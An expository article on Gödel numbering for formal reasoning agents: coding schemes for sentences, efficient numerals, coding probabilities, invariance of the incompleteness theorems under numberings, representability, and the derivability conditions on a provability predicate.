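# Gödel codes in a reasoning agent: how a logic can refer to its own sentences and assign them truth degrees and probabilities

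## What it means for a reasoner to refer to its own sentences

A Gödel code is a natural number that stands for a sentence of a formal language. Kurt Gödel introduced these codes in 1931. Once every sentence has a code, a logic about numbers can also express claims about sentences, for example that a certain sentence has a proof, or that its probability is one half. A computer program that reasons by formal proof needs this ability to reason about its own conclusions or those of another program built like it. Assigning the codes is easy, and most of the theory concerns which claims a reasoner can make about its own sentences without contradicting itself.

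### Language, theory and proof

A formal language has a set of symbols and exact rules for which strings of them are formulas. The language of arithmetic has the symbol 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", the signs +, × and =, brackets, variables such as x and y, and some logical symbols: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), → (if … then), ↔ (if and only if), ∀ (for every) and ∃ (there is). The formula ∃y (x = y + y) means that x is even, and it is neither true nor false until x has a value. A sentence is a formula in which no variable still needs a value, so it expresses a definite claim.

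The language has no digits. Its name for the number 2 is SS0, and its name for 5 is SSSSS0. Logicians call such an expression a numeral. The number 2 is distinct from the three-symbol numeral SS0, and the distinction becomes important once numbers start to stand for expressions.

A theory is a fixed set of axioms with rules of proof. One of the weakest theories of arithmetic in common use is Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which has seven axioms. Two of them govern addition:

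- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)

A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. In Q, we can prove that one and one make two by applying the second axiom to get S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), then the first to replace S0 + 0 by S0, which leaves S0 + S0 = SS0. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a mechanical procedure must be able to recognise a formal system's axioms and the correct uses of its rules. The same procedure can therefore check whether any list of formulas is a proof. Logicians write T ⊢ φ for "the theory T proves the sentence φ". A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory is useless because it proves every sentence.

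Q proves 0 + S0 = S0, 0 + SS0 = SS0, and so on for every numeral, but it cannot prove the general statement ∀x (0 + x = x). Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds the principle of induction, which says that if 0 has a property, and the successor of any number with the property also has it, then every number has it. PA can therefore prove the general statement, since the first addition axiom gives 0 + 0 = 0, and if 0 + x = x then 0 + Sx = S(0 + x) = Sx. PA needs a separate induction axiom for each formula that can describe a number, so it has infinitely many, but checking whether a sentence is one of them is still routine. From here on, T is a theory that contains PA unless stated otherwise.

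### Models, standard and nonstandard

We can show that Q has no proof of ∀x (0 + x = x), and not just that nobody has found one, by describing a model of Q in which the sentence is false. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, in which all the axioms are true. Whatever a theory proves is true in all its models. The standard model of arithmetic is the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with ordinary addition and multiplication, but Q has other models. One consists of the ordinary numbers and two extra objects, a and b, each of which is its own successor. Let x + a = b and x + b = a for every x, and let a + n = a and b + n = b for every ordinary number n. Both addition axioms hold. For example, x + Sa = x + a = b, and S(x + a) = Sb = b. With a suitable multiplication table, the remaining axioms hold too. But 0 + a = b, and b is not a, so the sentence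 is false in this model and Q does not prove it.

PA excludes this pair of extra elements because it proves that no number is its own successor, but it does not exclude all extra elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no consistent theory with mechanically recognisable axioms and enough arithmetic can single out the standard model. Every such theory also has nonstandard models, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. These models satisfy all the axioms, so the axioms cannot be used to distinguish the extra elements from ordinary numbers.

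A consistent theory leaves a sentence A undecided, proving neither A nor ¬A, exactly when A is true in some of the theory's models and false in others. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (Luo and Xu, 2026) uses this relation between models and proofs to define what it means for a theory to leave a question open. Both nonstandard models and this variation in truth between models come up again when we assign probabilities to sentences.

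### Names for sentences

The sentence "Vienna lies on the Danube" uses the word "Vienna" to talk about a city, while "'Vienna' has six letters" mentions the word to talk about the word itself. Writers often omit the quotation marks that show a word is being mentioned. A page on *use and mention* gives an example from John Stuart Mill, who wrote "Virtuous, for example, is the name of a class", where strict usage would put "Virtuous" in its own quotation marks. Readers can work out what Mill meant, but a proof checker can't, so a formal reasoner needs notation that marks the distinction.

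A related distinction is between the object language, which is the language under discussion, and the metalanguage, which is the language used to discuss it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* gives an example in which German is the object language and English is the metalanguage. In the preceding paragraphs, the object language was the language of arithmetic, and the metalanguage was English with some added symbols. The formula 0 = 0 belongs to arithmetic, but T ⊢ 0 = 0 is a statement about arithmetic and uses the sign ⊢, which is not a symbol of the formal language.

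A formal reasoner can use the sentence 0 = 0, but to say anything about that sentence it has to mention it. Arithmetic has no quotation marks and no vocabulary for symbols or proofs, so the reasoner can refer only to numbers.

Gödel used numbers in place of quotation. A mechanical rule gives every formula its own number, and the formula can be mechanically recovered from that number. Many such rules work. Under the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, the sentence 0 = 0 has the code 2430. The language of arithmetic already has a name for 2430, the numeral written as 2,430 copies of S followed by a 0. Logicians abbreviate this numeral as ⌜0 = 0⌝, and in general ⌜φ⌝ is the numeral for the code of φ.

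Codes are useful as names because the theory can express properties of a formula as arithmetic properties of its code. Under the same rule, a formula begins with a negation sign exactly when 512 divides its code and 1024 does not, and arithmetic can express this condition. Most properties of interest can be expressed in the same way but take far longer formulas. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it can have a code too, and "y is the code of a proof of the formula with code x" is then a relation between two numbers. A machine can check whether the relation holds by decoding both numbers. Arithmetic can express the relation by a formula, Prf(y, x), and the provability predicate Prov(x) is defined as ∃y Prf(y, x), meaning that some number codes a proof of the formula with code x.

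The sentence 0 = 0 is a claim about zero. The expression ⌜0 = 0⌝ is a name for the number 2430, so it is neither true nor false. The sentence Prov(⌜0 = 0⌝) is a claim about that number, and anyone who knows the coding can read it as the claim that T proves 0 = 0. It is the object-language counterpart of the metalanguage statement T ⊢ 0 = 0.

Prov(⌜φ⌝) can be true in a nonstandard model even when φ has no actual proof. The formula is true in a model when some element of that model fits its description of a code for a proof of φ. In a nonstandard model, an infinitely large element may fit that description even though no ordinary number does. Such an element doesn't code an actual proof, because an actual proof is a finite list with an ordinary number for its code.

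A second caution is that a statement about 2430 is about the sentence 0 = 0 only by a convention that people chose, which no axiom of T mentions. The diagonal lemma, a later step, produces sentences equivalent to claims about their own codes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading too much into the common description of such a sentence as one that "says of itself" that it has some property. T proves only that the sentence and the claim about its code have the same truth value, which is weaker than their having the same meaning.

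Gödel arrived at sentences that refer to themselves while working on another problem. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert had proposed to put all of mathematics into axioms and then prove the axioms free of contradiction. According to Zach, in *Kurt Gödel, 'Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme'*, Gödel wanted to contribute to this program by proving analysis (the theory of the real numbers) consistent relative to arithmetic. To do that, he needed to define truth for arithmetical sentences within arithmetic itself. He found that no such definition exists, but that arithmetic can define provability. Truth and provability must therefore be different properties, and a consistent theory of this kind has true sentences that it cannot prove. The 1931 paper argued for this and sketched a proof that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency,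 a result that ended Hilbert's program in its original form. The first detailed proof of that second result appeared in 1939, in a book by Hilbert and Paul Bernays.

### Why an agent would want them

Codes are useful to a program that acts on what it proves. Such a program could write a slightly better version of itself, which could then write another. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes this as an agent "tiling itself" and discusses how the first agent could trust the later ones to keep its goals. If they all reason from the same axioms, that trust would come from a formal proof that the later agents' conclusions will be true.

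An agent cannot check its successor's conclusions one by one in advance, because it does not know which ones the successor will reach. It needs a single statement that every sentence the successor proves is true. The variables of arithmetic range over numbers, so the agent can quantify over sentences only if each sentence has a number as its code. It can then write ∀x (Prov(x) → True(x)), where x ranges over the codes of sentences and Prov(x) means that the successor proves the sentence with code x.

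The agent might instead consider only one sentence at a time. Let φ be "the bridge will hold", in a language that has words for bridges as well as numbers. The agent would like to assert Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, meaning that if its successor proves that the bridge will hold, then it will. Even this statement needs a code, because it mentions φ on the left of the arrow and uses φ on the right. Trusting the successor means accepting the step from the mention to the use.

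The agent may not be able to prove these statements even though it can write them down. A theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski shows that T has no formula True(x) that works for all of its own sentences. A theorem of Martin Löb severely restricts which statements of the form Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ the agent can prove when the successor has the same axioms.

### Two kinds of degree

Besides classifying sentences as true or false, proved or not, a reasoner may want to assign each one a number between 0 and 1. Since each sentence has a numerical code, the reasoner can treat this assignment as a function on numbers. The assigned number could be a degree of truth or a probability, which are different but easy to confuse because they use the same scale.

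A truth degree measures how true a sentence is. Fuzzy logic, the branch of logic that studies such degrees, uses a scale from 0 for total falsity to 1 for total truth (*Fuzzy Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, someone who knows the exact temperature of a bowl of lukewarm soup may still want to call the sentence "the soup is hot" half true. A probability is how likely a sentence is to be true. If a coin lies hidden under a cup, the sentence "the coin shows heads" is already wholly true or wholly false, and its probability of 0.5 reflects ignorance of which.

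Truth degrees and probabilities can differ when sentences are combined. Suppose A has the value 0.5, and consider A ∧ ¬A. Under a common rule for truth degrees, ¬A has degree 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a conjunction has the smaller of its parts' degrees, so A ∧ ¬A has degree 0.5. This is reasonable for the soup, which is about as hot as it is not hot. But the probability of A ∧ ¬A is 0, because the coin cannot both show heads and not show heads.

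No rule for conjunction can make truth degrees behave like probabilities if the degree of a compound depends only on the degrees of its parts. When A and ¬A both have the value 0.5, any such rule must give A ∧ A and A ∧ ¬A the same degree, because its inputs are the same in both cases, yet their probabilities are 0.5 and 0. The probability of a conjunction also depends on how its parts are related, which cannot be determined from their separate probabilities.

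We can define probabilities for the sentences of a theory T by spreading a total weight of 1 over the models of T. The probability of a sentence is then the total weight of the models in which it is true. A ∧ ¬A is true in no model, so its probability is 0, and a sentence that T proves is true in every model, so its probability is 1. Only a sentence that is true in some models and false in others can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. This is awkward for a real program, because if T settles an enormous calculation, a sentence stating its result has probability 0 or 1 even though the program has not done the calculation and may never have the time.

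A builder has to take five steps in order, because each relies on the one before. The builder first chooses the codes, then gets T to compute with them, and then limits what the agent may assert about its own proofs. The last two steps are to assign truth degrees or probabilities to the codes and to find a procedure that computes these values.

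## Choosing how to encode the sentences

A coding rule must give every expression its own number, and a program must be able to convert expressions to numbers and back. Operations on formulas, such as negating one, joining two with ∧ or replacing a variable with a numeral, must also be computable from the codes alone. *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (Grabmayr, 2018) sets two conditions for rules that give different expressions different numbers. A program must be able to decide whether a given number is a code, and every operation that builds longer expressions from shorter ones must correspond to a computable function on codes. These conditions are enough for decoding, because a program can generate expressions one by one and compute their codes until one matches the given number.

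Infinitely many rules pass. They differ in how large the codes grow and in how easily arithmetic can describe the operations on them.

### Codes for rows of symbols

Fifteen symbols are enough for the language of arithmetic: 0, S, +, ×, =, two brackets, the six logical signs, the letter x, and a prime mark for making further variables such as x′ and x″. Suppose we number them from 1 to 15, with 1 for 0, 2 for S and 3 for =. The sentence S0=S0 then becomes the sequence 2, 1, 3, 2, 1.

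Gödel's own scheme turns such a sequence into a product of prime powers. The first symbol's number becomes the exponent of 2, the second's the exponent of 3, and so on through the primes:

2² × 3¹ × 5³ × 7² × 11¹ = 808,500

Every number above 1 has only one factorization into primes, so factoring 808,500 gives back the exponents 2, 1, 3, 2, 1 and no other sequence has this code. (The code 2430 for 0 = 0 came from the same scheme, with 1 for 0 and 5 for =.)

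A simpler scheme treats the symbol numbers as digits. In base 16, the digits 2, 1, 3, 2, 1 make

2 × 16⁴ + 1 × 16³ + 3 × 16² + 2 × 16 + 1 = 135,969

We join two strings by multiplying the first code by 16 once for each symbol in the second string and then adding the second code. Joining strings takes more work with prime powers, because every exponent of the second string has to move to a later prime.

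Neither scheme can give a symbol the number 0. In base 16, a leading zero disappears, so if the symbol 0 had the digit 0, the strings "0=0" and "=0" would share a code. With prime powers, a zero exponent at the end disappears. This mistake shows up as a formula that is shorter after decoding than it was before encoding.

In *Self-reference Upfront*, Grabmayr and Visser (2020) use a scheme closely related to the digit scheme. They list all strings by length, and alphabetically within each length, and take a string's position in the list as its code. With our fifteen symbols, the code of S0=S0 is 105,331. Every number codes some string in this scheme.

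### Codes for pairs, sequences and sets

A formula also has a grammatical structure, and a pairing function can code that structure directly. Cantor's pairing function gives every pair of numbers a number of its own:

⟨x, y⟩ = (x + y)(x + y + 1)/2 + y

Let 0 have the code 1, let St have the code ⟨2, code of t⟩, and let s=t have the code ⟨3, ⟨code of s, code of t⟩⟩. Then S0 has the code ⟨2, 1⟩ = 7, and S0=S0 has the code ⟨3, ⟨7, 7⟩⟩ = ⟨3, 112⟩ = 6,782. Brackets need no codes, since the nesting of the pairs shows the grouping. We can also compute the code of a formula's negation from the formula's code with a single pairing.

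Each pairing roughly squares the larger of its two numbers. The codes of S0, SS0, SSS0 and SSSS0, for example, are 7, 52, 1,537 and 1,186,567. Each added S roughly doubles the number of digits. The scheme therefore works for formulas that branch widely with little nesting, but deeply nested formulas get codes too long to be practical.

Prime powers and base 16 share a different drawback. To pick out the i-th symbol we need exponentiation, and the language has no sign for it. Gödel got around this with what he later named the β function, which uses only addition, multiplication and remainders:

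β(b, c, i) = the remainder when we divide b by 1 + (i + 1)c

Arithmetic can express remainders, since r is the remainder of b on division by m when r is less than m and b = qm + r for some q. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a number with any remainders we like, provided that no two of the divisors have a common factor and each remainder is smaller than its divisor. So every finite sequence can be produced by some b and c. For our sentence we can take c = 12, which gives the divisors 13, 25, 37, 49 and 61, and b = 30,625,051, which leaves the remainders 2, 1, 3, 2 and 1. The function also gives values past the end of the sequence. Here β(b, c, 5) is 18, which doesn't stand for any symbol, so a builder has to store the length of the sequence as well. The β function is mainly used to define exponentiation inside arithmetic, which then allows a more compact scheme.

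Ackermann's coding treats each number as a finite set. The number x belongs to the set coded by y when the x-th binary digit of y is 1, counting from the right and starting at 0. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so it codes the set {0, 2}. A sequence is then a set of pairs, each consisting of a position and a symbol number. With Cantor's pairing, S0=S0 becomes the set {5, 4, 18, 17, 16}, whose code is 2⁵ + 2⁴ + 2¹⁸ + 2¹⁷ + 2¹⁶ = 458,800. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) uses Ackermann's coding in a computer-checked proof of the incompleteness theorems. The coding is attractive because all the usual set-theoretic constructions of sequences, trees and functions carry over to numbers. But an element x adds 2ˣ to the code, so the codes of nested sets quickly become enormous.

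The table compares the schemes on our short sentence and on a sentence of 100 symbols.

| Scheme | Code of S0=S0 | Decimal digits in the code of a 100-symbol sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Prime powers | 808,500 | 220 if every symbol has number 1; about 1,750 if every symbol has number 8 |
| Base 16 | 135,969 | 120 or 121 |
| Position in a list by length | 105,331 | 117 or 118 |
| Cantor pairs | 6,782 | more than 10²⁹ for 0=SS…S0 |
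| β function | 30,625,051, with c = 12 | about 3,800 for b, with an economical c |
| Sets by binary digits | 458,800 | roughly 1,500 to 2,000 |

Small examples are a poor guide to code size, since the scheme that gives S0=S0 the smallest code gives a deeply nested sentence by far the largest. For a theorem about what T can prove, size hardly matters, because nobody has to write the numbers down. For a program that keeps its sentences in memory, the obvious default is digits in a fixed base, which store a 100-symbol sentence in 50 bytes.

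### Writing the code inside a sentence

A compact code does not help much if the numeral that names it is long. The code of S0=S0 is 135,969, and its numeral is 135,969 copies of S followed by a 0, so a sentence that mentions S0=S0 is over 135,000 symbols long. The numeral for the code of a 100-symbol sentence would have more than 10¹¹⁹ symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An agent that reasons about another agent's reasoning needs to mention sentences that mention other sentences, and each layer makes the length exponential in the previous length.

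Logicians who study weak theories of arithmetic avoid this with a binary style of numeral, which Grabmayr and Visser call efficient. The symbol 0 is an efficient numeral, and if α is one, then so are

- S(SS0 × α), whose value is twice α plus one
- SS(SS0 × α), whose value is twice α plus two

The efficient numeral for 5 is S(SS0 × SS(SS0 × 0)), because 5 is twice 2 plus one, and 2 is twice 0 plus two. It has 16 symbols, which is longer than the ordinary numeral SSSSS0, with 6. For 135,969, however, the efficient numeral has 125 symbols and the ordinary one has 135,970.

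Each doubling adds at most eight symbols. A code in base 16 needs about four doublings for each symbol of the sentence, so an efficient numeral is at most about 32 times as long as the sentence it names. A 100-symbol sentence gets a name of at most about 3,200 symbols. If another sentence mentions a sentence containing that name, the new name can have around 100,000 symbols, which is wasteful but still possible. Grabmayr and Visser give the corresponding bounds for their list-based codes. The code of the ordinary numeral for n grows exponentially with n, while the code of the efficient numeral stays below the polynomial 64(n + 1)⁴⁰.

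The change of notation affects which sentences can contain their own names, but not which claims about codes T can prove, because T proves that the two numerals for each number are equal.

### Coding degrees and probabilities

To write "this sentence has probability one half", an agent needs a way to refer to one half as well as to the sentence. A fraction is a pair of whole numbers, so a pairing function gives it a code. With Cantor's function, 1/2 gets ⟨1, 2⟩ = 8, but 2/4 gets ⟨2, 4⟩ = 25. The agent will treat these as different probabilities unless the builder allows only fractions in lowest terms or defines p/q and r/s as equal when p × s = q × r. Comparing two fractions also requires only multiplication, since p/q is less than r/s exactly when p × s is less than q × r.

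Real numbers are harder, because there are more of them than there are natural numbers and they cannot all have codes. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, define real values through approximations. Suppose f assigns a real number to each code x. A second function g takes the code x and a precision n, and returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of f(x):

|f(x) − g(x, n)| ≤ 2⁻ⁿ

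A formula of arithmetic that defines g also counts as defining f. One formula can therefore carry the values for every sentence at once.

For example, the agent can approximate √½, which is about 0.7071, as closely as needed without ever handling the real number itself. For each n, it finds the largest whole number m with 2m² ≤ 4ⁿ and returns m/2ⁿ. This gives 5/8 at n = 3 and 724/1024, or about 0.70703, at n = 10.

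But it loses a test for equality. Two values must be different if their approximations at precision n differ by more than 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, but no finite number of approximations can establish that they are equal. Mercier and colleagues therefore have to quantify over every n to state that a sentence has probability exactly 1. A program that tests for exactly 1 by comparing approximations may run forever. Testing whether a value is above 0.99 is safer, although this test also never finishes if the value is exactly 0.99.

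### Names that are not numbers

In the language of arithmetic, sentences have to be named by numbers, but a builder who can change the language has other options. The most familiar is quotation, which adds a new constant for each formula, written as the formula between quotation marks. Each name is then only two symbols longer than the formula it names. Quotation requires new axioms, because those of arithmetic don't cover joining quotations or substituting into them. A sentence also can't contain its own quotation, since it would have to be longer than itself, so self-reference has to come from some operation on strings.

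Grabmayr and Visser doubt that the numeral ⌜φ⌝ is a good analogue of the quotation of φ, though philosophers often treat it as a stand-in for that quotation. We can name the word "snow" by spelling out its letters or by giving it the label (1), and neither name contains the word. So we shouldn't assume that every good name contains the expression it names, as a quotation does.

Most programs store formulas as trees. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, Saitou and Noguchi define a formula as a data type with eight cases: the constants for true and false, a relation between terms, the negation of such a relation, and formulas made with "and", "or", "for every" and "there is". The type also records how many variables have yet to be bound by a quantifier, so Lean rejects any malformed formula. Operations such as substitution then need only one clause for each case. But T can describe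 only numbers, not Lean's trees, so to prove Gödel's theorems about T, Saitou and Noguchi also had to code formulas in arithmetic. They note that no encoding or construction is canonical, and that the work involves a lot of ad hoc combinatorics. To limit how much depends on the encoding, they first prove the theorems for any provability predicate that meets a few standard conditions, in any theory where the diagonal lemma holds. They then construct a particular predicate from a particular coding and check that it meets those conditions.

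A third kind of name refers to a sentence's meaning rather than its symbols. In English we form such names with "that", as in "that it will rain". The formal version is called intensional abstraction. Once a logic has a term for the proposition that φ, the claim that this proposition has probability 0.5 is an ordinary sentence that is either true or false. The computer scientist Zoran Majkić uses these terms to embed reasoning about probabilities in a single two-valued first-order logic. Earlier systems needed two logics, one for the propositional formulas and another for constraints on their probabilities. *Probabilistic Extension of Neuro-Symbolic AGI Robots based on Belnap's Typed Intensional FOL* (2026) extends the embedding to a four-valued logic. Its stated motivation is to separate a formula's truth from its probability, since Nilsson's earlier probabilistic logic treated the probability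 of a sentence as its truth value.

Abstraction terms are attractive for probability, since a probability plausibly belongs to a proposition and not to a string. They are much less useful for provability, because a proof checker has to read the symbols on each line and a proposition has no symbols. The builder also has to decide when two sentences, such as A ∧ B and B ∧ A, express the same proposition, whereas comparing two codes only requires checking whether the numbers are equal.

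### Whether the theorems depend on the coding

If a theorem held under one numbering and failed under another, it would be unclear what it showed about T. The logician Richard Heck made this point about Tarski's theorem on truth, which would be far less interesting if it applied only to some numberings.

The theorems can fail if the numbering is unrestricted. Grabmayr describes a numbering that gives even numbers to T's theorems and odd numbers to all other expressions, so "x is even" is true of exactly the codes of T's theorems. This formula also meets the standard formal conditions for a provability predicate. If T is consistent, the code of 0 = S0 is odd, and T can prove that it is odd. T therefore proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is supposed to rule out.

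The argument fails because the diagonal lemma does not hold. Suppose T proved some sentence G equivalent to "the code of G is odd".

1. If T proved G, then G's code would be even. T would prove that it is even and so would refute G, which a consistent theory cannot do.
2. So T does not prove G, and G's code is odd.
3. But T can prove that this particular number is odd, and so it proves G after all.

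That is a contradiction, so no such G exists. Giving even numbers to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic would similarly contradict Tarski's theorem, since "x is even" would then define truth.

No program could compute either numbering, because computing the codes would mean deciding what T proves or what is true. Grabmayr, following an idea of Visser's, also constructs subtler numberings that cause trouble. For certain theories T, there is a numbering under which negation is the only expression-building operation that is not computable, and "x codes a theorem" is still easily decidable. Since negation is not computable on the codes, neither is substitution into complex formulas, which the proof of the diagonal lemma depends on. A builder should therefore test every operation, not just the encoder. If a theory of this strength seems to prove its own consistency through a decidable provability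 predicate, then probably either the coding breaks these requirements or the theory is inconsistent.

The textbook author Peter Smith proposes accepting a numbering if a program can translate it into some standard numbering and back. Grabmayr objects that this test works only because the chosen standard is itself computable, so it presupposes the property it is meant to explain. If the even-and-odd numbering were the standard, we would accept the wrong numberings. Grabmayr's own two conditions refer to no standard, and they apply equally to strings, trees, finite sets and the nested pairs of the programming language LISP. By a theorem of Mal'cev from 1961, a program can translate between any two numberings of the same expressions that meet these conditions. Smith's test and Grabmayr's conditions therefore accept the same numberings, and whether a set of expressions is decidable does not depend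 on which of these numberings we use.

Grabmayr's main result is that Gödel's second theorem holds for every acceptable numbering. This removes one of three arbitrary choices that Visser had identified in any formal statement of consistency. The other two are the proof system and the formula that describes the axioms. Visser had earlier removed the dependence on the proof system while keeping the numbering and the formula fixed. Grabmayr's result also assumes that any formula expressing provability meets the standard conditions. Michael Detlefsen, the philosopher who first asked whether the theorem covers every reasonable consistency statement, rejects that assumption. Still, a builder can use any of the schemes in the table without affecting whether the theorem holds.

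### Numberings with self-reference built in

Whether a sentence can contain a name for itself is not invariant. In the plain language of arithmetic, with an ordinary numbering and ordinary numerals, a sentence generally cannot. The diagonal lemma gives only a sentence that T proves equivalent to a claim about that sentence's code. A common remedy is to add more function symbols to the language, so that a term in a sentence can have that sentence's own code as its value.

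Another option, which Saul Kripke suggested in a 1975 footnote, is to build self-reference into the numbering. Under a self-referential numbering, every formula A(x) has some number n that is the code of A(n), the sentence formed by replacing x with the numeral for n. That sentence contains the numeral for its own code, so the diagonal lemma becomes trivial.

Many logicians have dismissed such numberings as contrived. Their usual objection is that a reasonable numbering should be monotonic, meaning that an expression has a larger code than any of its parts. With ordinary numerals, this requirement does rule out self-referential numberings:

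- The numeral for n has n smaller numerals as parts, from 0 upwards.
- Their codes are all different and all smaller than the code of the numeral for n, which must therefore be at least n.
- The sentence A(n) contains this numeral, so its code is larger than n and cannot be n.

After a talk by Visser in 2018, the logician Joel Hamkins asked whether the same holds for efficient numerals. It does not. An efficient numeral for a large number has few parts, which leaves room for a construction by Grabmayr and Visser. They start from a list of all expressions, some of which contain a placeholder. At stage k, they replace any placeholder in the k-th expression with the efficient numeral for 2ᵏ⁺⁴. They then add the parts of this expression to a new list and pad the list with ordinary numerals, so that an expression that had a placeholder lands at position 2ᵏ⁺⁴. An expression's position in the new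 list is its code, so the finished expression contains the numeral for its own code, and every part still comes before the whole.

Volker Halbach has proposed the stricter requirement that the name of an expression must also have a larger code than the expression, as a quotation would. This rules out self-referential numberings for every style of numeral. But Grabmayr and Visser construct another numbering that meets Halbach's requirement and still gives every formula A(x) a term t whose value is the code of A(t), though t is not the efficient numeral for that code. The numbering is also easy to compute, since a large share of the syntactic operations correspond to elementary functions on codes. Either a reasonable numbering must meet more conditions than logicians usually require, or the plain language of arithmetic already has sentences that name themselves, and Grabmayr and Visser leave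 open which is right.

The choice of numbering affects formal theories of truth. The same string A(t) can be about itself under one numbering and about an unrelated sentence, or no sentence, under another. Some theories let the truth predicate apply to sentences that contain it. Grabmayr and Visser show that the consistency of certain such theories can depend on the numbering, even among numberings that are easy to compute and monotonic in Halbach's strict sense. A builder who adds axioms about truth to an agent therefore cannot assume that a consistency proof for one coding covers another.

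## Making the logic compute with its own codes

Once the coding is chosen, the builder still has to write the formulas about codes, such as Prf(y, x), that T will reason with. These formulas have to be true of the right numbers, and T has to prove the right answer in each particular case.

### Formulas that T can evaluate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways a formula A(x) can match a set of numbers. As before, A(n) is the sentence we get by replacing x with the numeral for n.

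- A defines the set if A(n) is true for exactly the numbers n in the set.
- A weakly represents the set in T if T proves A(n) for exactly the numbers n in the set.
- A strongly represents the set in T if T proves A(n) for every n in the set and proves ¬A(n) for every n outside it.

Textbooks define "strongly represent" and "weakly represent" in different ways. In a consistent theory that contains Q and whose axioms a program can recognise, formulas strongly represent exactly the sets whose membership a program can decide. They weakly represent exactly the sets whose members a program can list, even if the list never ends.

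In the base-16 scheme, 0 has the symbol number 1 and S has 2. A string ends in the symbol 0 exactly when its code leaves remainder 1 on division by 16, so the formula ∃y (x = 16 × y + 1) expresses "x ends in 0" (with numerals in place of 16 and 1). The code of "S0=S0" is 135,969, which is 16 × 8,498 + 1, and T proves the formula for this number by using 8,498 as y. Dropping the last symbol leaves "S0=S", whose code is 8,498. This is 16 × 531 + 2, so T refutes the formula for it.

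Properties of whole formulas and proofs need longer definitions, and the builder writes them in this order:

1. "x codes a formula" means that some list of codes ends in x, and that each entry either codes an equation between terms or comes from earlier entries by adding a negation, a connective or a quantifier. Gödel's β function lets arithmetic express "there is a list".
2. Sub(x, n, y) means that y codes the result of replacing the free variable of formula x with the numeral for n. Its definition follows the same list and keeps a second list of the altered formulas.
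3. "z follows from x and y" means, for the rule called modus ponens, that x codes some A, y codes A → B and z codes B.
4. Prf(y, x) means that y codes a list of formulas ending in x, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier entries.

According to *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024), Gödel needed a chain of 46 definitions over four pages to get this far. Oberhoff instead writes the proof checker as a program of a few lines and relies on a general theorem that Q represents every computable function. Q represents a function f if there is a formula F(x, y) such that, whenever f(n) = m, Q proves F(n, m) and proves that no other y satisfies F(n, y).

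The proof builds all computable functions from a few simple ones. The starting stock is zero, adding one, picking out one of several inputs, testing two numbers for equality, addition and multiplication. There are two ways to make new functions from old. One feeds the output of some functions into another. The other searches for the least y with g(x, y) = 0, and its formula is

g(x, y) = 0 ∧ ∀z < y ¬(g(x, z) = 0)

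Suppose the search stops at 3. The proof in Q must then show that 0, 1 and 2 all fail. Q proves that every z below 3 is 0, 1 or 2, so checking ∀z < 3 reduces to three separate calculations. Q also proves that every number is below 3, equal to 3 or above 3, which is used to rule out any other answer.

Computing with codes requires almost no general laws of arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi prove Gödel's first theorem for theories whose only required arithmetic is R₀, which is even weaker than Q. The arithmetical axioms of R₀ give the correct sums and products of particular numerals, state that different numerals name different numbers, and state for each n that the numbers below n are 0, 1 and so on up to n − 1.

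A program can decide whether y codes a proof of x, so T proves or refutes Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) for each n. Prov(x) is defined as ∃y Prf(y, x), so the search for y has no bound. If φ has a proof, T can prove Prov(⌜φ⌝) by giving the proof's code. If φ has none, T refutes Prf(0, ⌜φ⌝), Prf(1, ⌜φ⌝) and every later case, but one finite proof can't go through infinitely many cases, so T may have no proof of ¬Prov(⌜φ⌝) even though that sentence is true.

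Prov(⌜φ⌝) is a Σ₁ sentence, which consists of some ∃ quantifiers in front of a formula whose quantifiers are all bounded. Q proves every true Σ₁ sentence, since a proof only has to verify numbers that make the formula true, but Q may fail to refute a false one.

### Three conditions on Prov

For the theorems that follow, it isn't enough that Prov is true of the right numbers. T also has to prove some general facts about it. The standard list, which Löb published in 1955, has three conditions:

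- **D1:** if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ Prov(⌜φ⌝).
- **D2:** T ⊢ Prov(⌜φ → ψ⌝) → (Prov(⌜φ⌝) → Prov(⌜ψ⌝)).
- **D3:** T ⊢ Prov(⌜φ⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜φ⌝)⌝).

(Some texts, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, number D2 and D3 the other way round.)

D1 and D3 look alike, but D3 matters when T has no proof of φ and a derivation in T assumes that one exists. When T does prove φ, D1 is enough. For example, T proves 0 = 0, so by D1 it proves Prov(⌜0 = 0⌝), and by D1 again it proves Prov(⌜Prov(⌜0 = 0⌝)⌝).

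D1 holds because T proves every true Σ₁ sentence. For D2, T must prove that a proof of φ → ψ, followed by a proof of φ and then the line ψ, is a proof of ψ. This is easy for a single example, but proving it for arbitrary proofs requires general laws about lists, such as that the length of two joined lists is the sum of their lengths. Proving these laws takes induction.

D3 takes the most work to prove. The usual method is to show that T proves σ → Prov(⌜σ⌝) for every Σ₁ sentence σ, and then to let σ be Prov(⌜φ⌝). This requires an induction on how σ is built, and each step depends on the details of how Prov was defined. Oberhoff avoids most of this work by changing the predicate so that proofs may use an extra rule, which allows the step from any line A to the line "A is provable", where "provable" refers to the new predicate itself. (The diagonal lemma below uses the method that makes this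 circular definition possible.) D3 then follows by adding the line "φ is provable" to a proof of φ. The extra rule yields no new theorems, since by D1 T already proves "A is provable" whenever it proves A.

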